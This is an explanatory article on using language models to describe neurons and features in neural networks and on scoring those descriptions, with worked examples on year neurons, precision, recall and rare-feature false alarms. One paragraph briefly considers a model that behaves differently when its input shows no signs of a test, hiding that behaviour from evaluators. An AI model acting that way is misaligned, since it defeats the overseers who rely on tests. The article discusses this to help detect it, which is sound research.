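# Using AI to explain neural networks, and checking that the explanations are correct

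## What an explanation of a neural network is, and what makes it correct

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps by which the finished network reaches an answer, and they almost always do not know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability looks for those steps inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Language models now write many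 of the hypotheses, and AI agents have begun to design and run the tests as well. Anyone who relies on their output needs to know what makes an explanation correct, and how that differs from merely fitting the data at hand.

### The parts of a network

A small example introduces the basic vocabulary. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it splits this start year into "17" and "32". A sensible next token is any number above 32. GPT-2 small mostly gets this right. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability it gave to later years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total it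 gave to all other years.

While the network processes the sentence, each of its parts produces a number or a list of numbers, called the part's activation. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to a later one. In the example, several heads copy the "32" to the end of the sentence, where the network makes its prediction. An MLP processes the information at each position separately. Each MLP in GPT-2 small consists of 3,072 neurons, each of which produces one number. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, from which later heads and MLPs take their input. The final sum determines the probabilities of the next token.

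A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour. For the year task, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit made up of a few attention heads, which transmit the start year, and four MLPs in the later layers, which raise the probability of larger numbers. When they gave the real start years only to the circuit and misleading ones to the rest of the network, the model kept about nine tenths of its performance.

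Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to explain individually. One hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons and using only a few concepts at a time. Researchers therefore also look for features, directions in the space of activations that they treat as one concept each. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the sentence about the war, it might produce one feature for eighteenth-century dates, one for armed conflict and a handful of others. A "component" is any part that someone explains as a unit, such as a neuron, a head or a feature.

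Hanna and colleagues worked out their circuit by hand, but explaining a whole model that way would take too long. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 but a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 working years to describe them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the descriptions instead, and their employer, OpenAI, published the full set. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, reports that researchers at Anthropic have since extracted millions of features from production models, and Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. People cannot read explanations of that many features, let alone check them.

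### Three kinds of claim

The claim that a neuron in a language model becomes active on years describes only which inputs activate it. A second kind of claim describes the neuron's effect on the output. When the neuron is active, it might lead the model to give more probability to the numbers from 33 to 60, or it might have no noticeable effect. The most ambitious kind of claim describes the steps by which the network reaches a result: which components detect the year, what they pass on, and how later components turn that into a prediction.

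Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish between information that a network encodes and information that it uses. In the year task, for example, Hanna and colleagues found that the activations entering the MLPs were neatly ordered by start year, which seems useful for comparing numbers. Yet when they removed the directions that carried this order, the model's performance changed little.

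Knowing what a network computes also doesn't tell us how it computes it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. "It adds the numbers" correctly described its inputs and outputs. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method that uses a Fourier transform, which expresses quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

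Published work often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports, frequently because of a verb such as "encodes". They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, but a reader who accepts the stronger reading will still believe more about the component than anyone has shown.

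### Empirically accurate and correct

Even a modest claim about what makes a component active can fit the data and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues treat a description as a prediction that the component will be active on every input the description covers and on no others. Precision and recall measure how well this prediction holds. Precision is the share of covered inputs on which the component is active, and recall is the share of inputs activating the component that the description covers.

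A neuron might fire (become active) on all 100 four-digit numbers in a corpus, a collection of texts, and on nothing else. Of these numbers, 96 are years, and the other four are prices and house numbers. An explainer, the AI system that produces the explanation, receives a sample of the activations and proposes "fires on years". The neuron fires on all 96 years, so the description's precision is 100%. The description misses the other four activations, so its recall is 96%. "Fires on four-digit numbers" reaches 100% on both. Many people would accept either description. But if the network then processes a parts catalogue with 100 four-digit part numbers and no years, the neuron fires 100 times, and "fires on years" accounts for none of those activations.

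| Description | Precision, corpus | Recall, corpus | Recall, parts catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fires on years" | 96 of 96 (100%) | 96 of 100 (96%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| "Fires on four-digit numbers" | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

An explanation is empirically accurate if its predictions match the network's behavior on the tested inputs. It is correct if it states the mechanism the network uses, in which case it also holds on new inputs and under interventions (deliberate changes to a component's activation or weights). The explanation "fires on years" is highly accurate on the corpus but not correct. Accuracy depends on the inputs tested, so the same explanation can be highly accurate on one dataset and not at all accurate on another.

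It was also lucky that the corpus in the example included some numbers that were not years. If all 100 had been years, both descriptions would have scored 100% throughout, and no scorer could have chosen between them on that evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Here, the parts catalogue separates the two descriptions. But the neuron might respond to any run of four digits, including the middle of a telephone number, and neither collection would show this if it contained no such runs.

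Real descriptions can be inaccurate and ambiguous. GPT-4 described a neuron in GPT-2 XL as "years, specifically four-digit years". Huang and colleagues found that the neuron fired on 1959 in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, failed to fire on 2003 in a sentence about re-entry, and fired in a sentence about revamping a website. They also object to the word "specifically", which may restrict the claim to four-digit years or may only name the typical case, so it is unclear whether the description predicts any activity on the year 800. A description can't be checked until somebody settles which inputs it covers.

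### Where the data run out

Researchers cannot run a network on every input it will ever receive, and the inputs they miss are often the important ones. If they could test every input, empirical accuracy would be enough for many purposes.

Tests most easily miss errors that involve rare inputs. Huang and colleagues discuss a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", five randomly drawn texts have only about a 0.5% chance of including one, so a test of that size will almost always miss the error.

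An explanation can also fail in new situations, because a whole collection of texts may lack the cases that would expose a mistake. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear meaning. Across four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, and randomly chosen directions looked about as meaningful as the neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of each collection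 and recommend testing on several. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accepts that advice and also attributes the illusion to the study's looking only at the strongest activations.

The year circuit also failed in a new situation. In sentences like "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right continuation is a number smaller than 32. GPT-2 small predicted larger numbers, using the same circuit. The explanation that the network uses this circuit when a sentence calls for a later year would have passed every test on the original sentences.

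Behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains no signs of a test is even harder to explain, because none of the activations that researchers record in recognisable tests come from that behaviour. A description can then fit all the data and still omit the part that matters most, and more data of the same kind will not help. A correct explanation would include the component that responds to signs of a test and how the model's computation changes when that component is inactive, so a reader could work out the hidden behaviour without having seen it.

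Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic position among some researchers, who judge an interpretability method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not it yields an understanding of the network. This seems a reasonable standard for exploration, or where future inputs will closely resemble the tested ones. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports conclusions about another only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the first and fail on the second. This reply is persuasive for safety-critical uses, because the conditions of use will rarely match those of the test.

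### Correct at what level of detail

Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be correct. One account of the year task is that attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence and later MLPs then make larger numbers more likely. A finer account describes the neurons inside one of those MLPs, where Hanna and colleagues found no single neuron that performs the comparison. Each of the important neurons makes some end years more likely and others less likely, and the summed outputs of the top ten give a rough version of "greater than". The finer account explains how the coarser one comes about. Equally valid explanations may thus differ in their level of abstraction, which Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) list in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* as one reason it is hard to grade explanations automatically.

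Some disagreements between explanations are about more than detail. Hanna and colleagues could not settle whether the MLPs work with a general representation of numbers or retrieve a memorised list of the years that come after each start year, and they suspect something in between. These are rival explanations, and they predict different behaviour on numbers that were rare in the training data.

A coarse description should also state which inputs it applies to. Earlier researchers had labelled an attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues re-examined the head on 150 texts from a general collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may hold for some of the sentences in the earlier study, but it doesn't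 describe how the head behaves in general.

### From agreement to guarantee

Checks on an explanation differ in how many rival explanations they can exclude. Agreement with recorded activations is the weakest check and the easiest to run. Joshi and colleagues place it on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, because it shows only that the description and the activity are correlated. Interventions are one rung higher. If researchers change a component and the output shifts as the explanation predicts, they have evidence that the component is a cause. That evidence covers only the prompts they tried, usually only on average, and other components may be able to produce the same behaviour. The top rung concerns what would have happened on one particular input if the component had been different. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable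 without controlled supervision.

When researchers build a mechanism into a network themselves, they have ground truth, a known right answer, so these networks test the explainer more than any single explanation. A theory describes how a large number of components work together, and it has to predict behaviour in cases that weren't used to build it. The strongest check is a derived guarantee, a mathematical proof from the weights that the network's output stays within some bound on every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has tried.

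## Having a language model describe a neuron or feature

To produce most automated descriptions of neurons and features, researchers collect passages of text on which a component was active, show them to a language model and ask what the passages have in common. The language model answers in one pass, usually with a phrase or a sentence, and cannot test inputs of its own, so its answer depends heavily on which passages the researchers choose.

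### The procedure

The target network first processes a large corpus while a program records the component's activation on every token. A million tokens would yield about 300 billion activations from the neurons of GPT-2 XL, so researchers usually keep only a few short passages for each neuron, typically those with the strongest activations.

The explainer has to see both the text and the activations. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of showing them. A prompt modelled on the work of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI lists the top five passages token by token, with each token followed by its activation. A prompt modelled on later work by Paulo and colleagues (2024) shows the top 20 passages as ordinary text, with marks around the tokens that activated the component. The first format gives more information about activation strength, but marked passages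 are easier to read and take up less space, so more of them fit into a prompt.

Both prompts start with instructions and three solved examples. The prompt with numbers ends by asking the explainer to complete a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". This wording encourages a single answer and presupposes that the neuron detects something in the text. The explainer can complete the sentence just as fluently when the neuron responds to two unrelated things or mainly makes a certain word more likely.

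The choice of prompt and explainer can also change which inputs a description covers. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such descriptions, lists two for the same feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described the feature as "Anglic". OpenAI's o4-mini, given a different prompt, wrote that the feature fires on the word "Anglican" in the sense of the church. Only the first description covers a phrase such as "Anglicised spelling", and the procedure itself does not determine which description is right.

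### Early results

Bills and colleagues were the first to apply the procedure to every neuron of a language model. They had GPT-4 describe each neuron of GPT-2 XL, then use the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored, up to a maximum of 1. Only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, and Cammarata, who started the project, calls this its most generous measure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He also describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which a human rater graded neurons of a very small language model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

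These results could mean that the neurons had no function a short description could capture, or that GPT-4 failed to find the right description because it saw only five passages and had one attempt. Much of the field settled on the first explanation and turned from neurons to features. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline that can describe millions of sparse-autoencoder features, and they found features much easier to describe than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons on each token. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports similar evidence from AlexNet, an early image classifier. It compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of the network and were harder for people to understand.

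Choi and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, kept to neurons and improved the explainer by training a small language model specifically to write neuron descriptions. The model proposed several descriptions for each neuron, and a second model picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. This made it affordable to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has nearly 460,000. Public collections have grown quickly since then. In November 2026, Neuronpedia offered data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

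### Which passages to show

Showing the explainer only the strongest activations tends to produce a specific description that is too narrow. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic, but responds more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. An explainer that sees only the top passages will probably write "the Titanic" and miss the rest. If the researchers also include passages with medium and weak activations, the explainer may notice the wider theme. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on this wider range of passages hold for a broader set of contexts. However, these descriptions are often vaguer, and if the weak activations have no common theme, the explainer may invent one.

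Whether a description should cover the weak activations depends on how much they affect the network's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested this in image classifiers by setting neurons to zero and measuring how the output changed. The strongest activations accounted for only a small part of a neuron's effect, which suggests that a description based on the top passages can miss most of what the neuron does. More recent evidence from a language model, discussed below, suggests the opposite.

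A neuron may also respond strongly to several different things. If three of the five passages that activate it most are about chess and two are about tax law, an explainer that has to give one answer will either leave out tax law or write something so general that it covers both. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the strongest passages into groups and describes each group separately. This works only if the sorting is right. Passages that look unrelated may share something that a reader has overlooked, in which case the method reports two functions where there is one.

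Besides passages on which the component was active, researchers can include near misses, which resemble those passages but leave the component inactive. Suppose the explainer is given only passages containing years for the neuron above that fires on four-digit numbers. The descriptions "numbers" and "years" both fit. Adding a passage with the number 850, on which the neuron was inactive, rules out "numbers", which is too broad. Ruling out "years", which is too narrow, requires a passage in which the neuron fires on something else, such as a four-digit price or part number. A prompt with only the top five passages lacks both near misses and varied active passages.

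Near misses are harder to collect than strong activations because someone first has to decide what counts as near. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 do this by writing sentences that might prove its own description of the neuron wrong. GPT-4 then revised the description based on how the neuron responded, which improved the scores and was a first step towards explainers that design their own experiments.

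### Free text or a restricted language

An explainer's description in ordinary English can be hedged, rambling and unclear about which inputs it covers. Boggust and colleagues had the explainer write in a small formal language instead. They call its expressions semantic regexes, after the regular expressions that programmers use to search text.

The language has three basic elements. `[:symbol color:]` matches only that exact string, `[:lexeme color:]` also matches variants such as "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches words for colours, such as "red" and "blue". The explainer can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, mark an element as optional or restrict an expression to a context such as politics. For example, an article followed by an optional colour and a flower matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". Boggust and colleagues developed these elements by examining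 thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding to the language until it could describe all of them.

They then compared three methods on 100 features from each layer of GPT-2 small and of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the descriptions.

| Method | Passages shown | How activations appear | Median length of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token list, after Bills and colleagues | Top 5 | A number after every token | 55 characters |
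| Marked text, after Paulo and colleagues | Top 20 | Marks around active tokens | 139 characters |
| Semantic regex | Top 10 | Marks around active tokens | 41 characters |

The regexes were shorter than the English descriptions and about as accurate. One measure tests whether text written to fit a description activates the feature. On this measure, the regexes did at least as well as both kinds of English description for all three sets of features. On most measures, they also beat the token list for two of the three sets. Part of that advantage may come from the explainer being given ten passages when it wrote regexes but only five when it worked from the token list. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the descriptions, and a different grader might have ranked the methods differently.

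The main benefit of regexes may be consistency. Networks often contain several features that respond to nearly the same thing. Free text tends to describe each one a little differently, whereas similar features are more likely to get matching regexes, which makes duplicates easier to find. In one example from Boggust and colleagues, the English description was a long phrase about the sequence 54 standing for a year, a time or some other number often linked to events, and the regex was `[:symbol 54:]`. People in a user study also formed more accurate ideas of what a feature does when they had regexes.

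The formal language does not remove all ambiguity. An explainer has to write an expression such as `[:field year:]` instead of "years, specifically four-digit years", the description that Huang and colleagues criticised. But somebody still has to decide whether "800" or "the year of the flood" belongs to that field. The remaining ambiguity is easier to spot because it is in what the category covers rather than in the wording of the description.

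### Describing what a component adds to the output

Every method so far describes the inputs that activate a component, but not what the component then does. A neuron in an MLP multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as something that pushes the model in one fixed direction when the context activates it.

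Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to describe how a component affects the network's output. The first multiplies the component's output vector by the matrix that the network uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for every token. The component directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores, and an explainer can summarise the list. This method takes little compute because it requires no corpus, but it leaves out anything that later layers do with the component's output. The second method amplifies the component while the network processes some text and records which tokens become more likely. It accounts for later layers but requires running the network.

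Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified features and compared the effects with descriptions of those features. Descriptions based on a feature's inputs often failed to match the effect of amplifying it. Descriptions based on its outputs matched the effect better, and combining the two best predicted both the inputs and the effect. Output-based descriptions also helped them find inputs that activated some features that had seemed inactive.

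An input-based description can miss a neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description by Choi and colleagues does not mention John, although the list of tokens the neuron promotes includes it. The name is easy to miss when looking at passages about password cracking and the Bible, particularly if it has not yet appeared in the text.

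There is a further complication with this neuron, which matters for counting how many jobs neurons have. In Llama and most other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

x is the residual stream entering the layer, and g and u are two lists of numbers the neuron's training produced. SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and passes large positive inputs on almost unchanged, so the first term works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · x decides whether the activation is positive or negative. A negative activation pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to the output vector. Whenever the "John" neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so anyone who read its output vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

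Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested three common objections to explaining models neuron by neuron: that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They examined what neurons contribute to the output and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact.

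The 1% figure refers to sampled cases rather than neurons, and to what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. The "John" neuron would pass because it adds one concept each time, although its inputs are as unrelated as those of any neuron in the older literature. The study therefore does not refute the first objection as a statement about inputs, but it disputes the inference that a neuron with mixed inputs can have no clear meaning. The study seems right about "John", but predicting when the neuron will fire still requires a description of its inputs.

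### Goodfire's audit

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had by then moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, made a bolder case for neurons. He argues in his essay that neurons had looked unintelligible more because of poor tools and hasty explanations than because networks are tangled. His main evidence is a series of neurons that turned out to be more unified than anyone had noticed.

The best-known neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things is in an image model from 2014. It responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers, including Cammarata, cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*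 (2026), quotes a case from a language model in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali suggested the same connection. An explainer given only the raw strings would have reported an arbitrary mixture.

When a neuron responds to different things, Cammarata believes it usually started by detecting one thing and then extended to related things step by step, a process he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who sees only the first and last will find no connection.

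This kind of reasoning is risky because a resourceful reader can find something in common among almost any set of passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions in BERT looked about as meaningful as neurons. A unifying description is more trustworthy when it predicts new cases, as the V shape has to some extent. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron fires for pool tables but not for the muzzle of a dobermann. The description "cats and cars" would not have predicted the pool tables or the foxes.

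Cammarata also reports results from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive and strongly negative has two. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, some with trillions of parameters.

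In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLPs consist of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This is the evidence mentioned above that weak activations matter less than the work on image classifiers implied. It also supports describing neurons mainly by their strong activations, at least in this model.

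Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons its output affects, then grouping these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others. One neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

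AI agents wrote the descriptions. They ran experiments on the neurons instead of summarising a fixed set of passages, so these descriptions had an advantage over those of 2023. Tigges and colleagues then gave the descriptions to other models and tested what they could do with them:

- In the detection test, a judge model had to decide whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
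- In the simulation test, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could have been repaired.
- For input synthesis, a model wrote text to fit the description. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result comes from the least demanding of these tests. Random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron, so even a rough description is usually enough to tell them apart. "Fires on years" would do well on such a test for the four-digit neuron, as long as most of the numbers in the active passages were years. The simulation result is more informative because it tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the network depends on, though it covers only the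 strong activations. Input synthesis shows that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but it cannot rule out that other things activate them too.

### What counts as one job

The figures of 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023 and 90% in 2026 come from different tests, as thezvi points out, though the apparent jump caused much of the excitement about Goodfire's work. In 2023 a neuron counted as interpretable if GPT-4's description predicted its activations on individual tokens closely enough. In the audit of Qwen3-32B, a pole counted if its activations seemed to serve one main job. A neuron that fires on some surnames and not on others may have an obvious job and still fail the earlier test, because no short description predicts which surnames activate it.

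Counting poles instead of neurons can also change how many units appear to have a single job. If every neuron in a network had one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative, every pole would have a single job but no neuron would. This hardly arises in GPT-2 XL, because its neurons have no separate gate and their activations barely go below zero.

A better comparison comes from Cammarata, who Hindustan Times reports returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. Since the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient standard or both. To separate the two, someone could score the new descriptions of those 500 neurons by the 2023 method.

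According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still looked to him like neurons with multiple meanings. Someone who accepts a chain of associations as one job will count the "do it yourself" neuron as having a single meaning, but someone who wants a description that predicts which new inputs activate it will not, because knowing that it responds to "iy" doesn't indicate what else is in the chain.

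Cammarata had conceded part of this in the essay. He writes that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing, and that he included a rough number because early readers felt lost without it. He thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many do. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) adds that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The companion paper partly answers Nanda's objection, since Tigges and colleagues count modes by how a neuron interacts with the rest of the network and treat similarity of meaning as secondary. They also claim less than the essay does, saying only that a majority of neurons have a single or clearly dominant mode.

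Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have the full picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together play a part in a plan that is not apparent from either description. Cammarata instead expects each new finding to constrain the interpretation of the others and make the whole easier to understand.

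The number of neurons involved in a single prediction indicates how large that whole is. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing prediction error to rise by 2.9% in each. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also corrects the original result. Goodfire had left out one expert, which processes every token, and including it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. These results are unreviewed and do not bear on whether each neuron has one main job. The group says it will test the 90% claim next with its own labelling study.

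## Scoring a description against the network's activations

A score for a description compares the component's real activations on some test inputs with the activations that a reader of the description would expect on the same inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that 19 published methods all make this comparison, although they look very different. The methods differ in where the expected activations come from, which inputs they test, and which formula they use to compare the two sets of activations. Each of these choices can cause the score to miss a mistake in the description.

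### Four common scores

In simulation, the score that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, a scorer (usually a language model) predicts each token's activation from the description, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations, over all tokens in the test set:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose a test set has ten tokens, including a year, a part number and "850". The neuron that fires on four-digit numbers activates at 10 on the year and the part number and at 0 on the other eight. "Fires on four-digit numbers" predicts this perfectly and scores 1. "Fires on years" misses the part number and scores 0.67. "Fires on numbers" wrongly includes "850" and scores 0.76. Multiplying all the predictions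 by the same positive factor would change none of these scores, so the predictions have to match the pattern of the real activations but not their scale.

Simulation takes a lot of computation because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Bills and colleagues therefore tested each description on only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

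Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper scores for sparse-autoencoder features. Such a feature is inactive on almost all text, so they considered it more important to predict whether it is active than how strongly. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it. A prompt reproduced in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tells the scorer that it is a meticulous linguistics researcher and asks for a list of ones and zeros. A common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

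balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages with the answer "yes" + share of inactive passages with the answer "no")

Random guessing scores 50%. Other pipelines use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In active passages the marks are on tokens that activated the feature, and in inactive passages they are on other tokens. Fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than the other new scores do.

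When detection and fuzzing disagree, the difference can reveal that a description leaves out context. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and the description is "the word bank". The description scores well in fuzzing, because the marks in active passages are on "bank" and those in inactive passages are mostly on other words. In detection, the scorer will wrongly answer "yes" to an inactive passage about money that contains the word. Paulo and colleagues note that this difference appears mainly with common tokens, since a rare one will hardly ever appear in the inactive passages.

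Generation scores start from the description instead of existing text. A language model writes new passages to fit the description, and the target network processes them. Boggust and colleagues used a generation score called clarity, which compares the feature's activations on the new passages with its activations on random text:

clarity = 2 × AUC − 1

Here, the AUC is the probability that a new passage activates the feature more strongly than a random one. The description "fires on years" would get an almost perfect clarity score for the four-digit neuron, because every year the model writes activates it. "Fires on numbers" would score lower, because some of the new numbers wouldn't have four digits.

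| Score | Description too broad | Description too narrow | Description right only for strong activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random passages | Usually missed | Caught if the top passages are varied | Usually missed |
| Detection | Caught only if the inactive passages include near misses | Caught if the active passages are varied | Caught if the test includes weak activations |
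| Fuzzing | Caught only if the marks in inactive passages include near misses | Caught if the active passages are varied | Caught if the test includes weak activations |
| Clarity | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Two further scores from Paulo and colleagues don't require yes-or-no answers from a language model. The first, which is the fastest of all their scores, uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into vectors and checks whether the active passages are the most similar to the description. The second measures whether a language model predicts active passages better when given the description, and it agrees least with their other scores.

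### Rare features and false alarms

Test sets for detection and fuzzing often contain a much higher share of active passages than ordinary text does, which can make a poor description look good. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and a scorer using its description catches 90% of the active tokens but wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the scorer is right 92.5% of the time.

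A million tokens of ordinary text would contain 1,000 active tokens and 999,000 inactive ones. The scorer would correctly flag 900 of the active tokens but also flag 49,950 inactive ones. Only about 1.8% of its 50,850 positive predictions would be right.

| Measure | Equal halves | Real frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |
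| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |

Balanced accuracy is the same in both columns because it gives active and inactive tokens equal weight as groups, whatever their numbers. Ordinary accuracy would be no better a measure, because at the real frequency it is 95%, while a description that never predicts activity would get 99.9%. Precision and correlation reveal the false alarms, provided that active tokens appear in the test set at roughly their natural frequency.

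A 92.5% score shows that the description contains real information about the feature, since an active token is 18 times as likely as an inactive one to get a positive prediction. But anyone who used the description to find passages on which the feature is active would be wrong in about 98 of 100 cases.

### Testing the formulas

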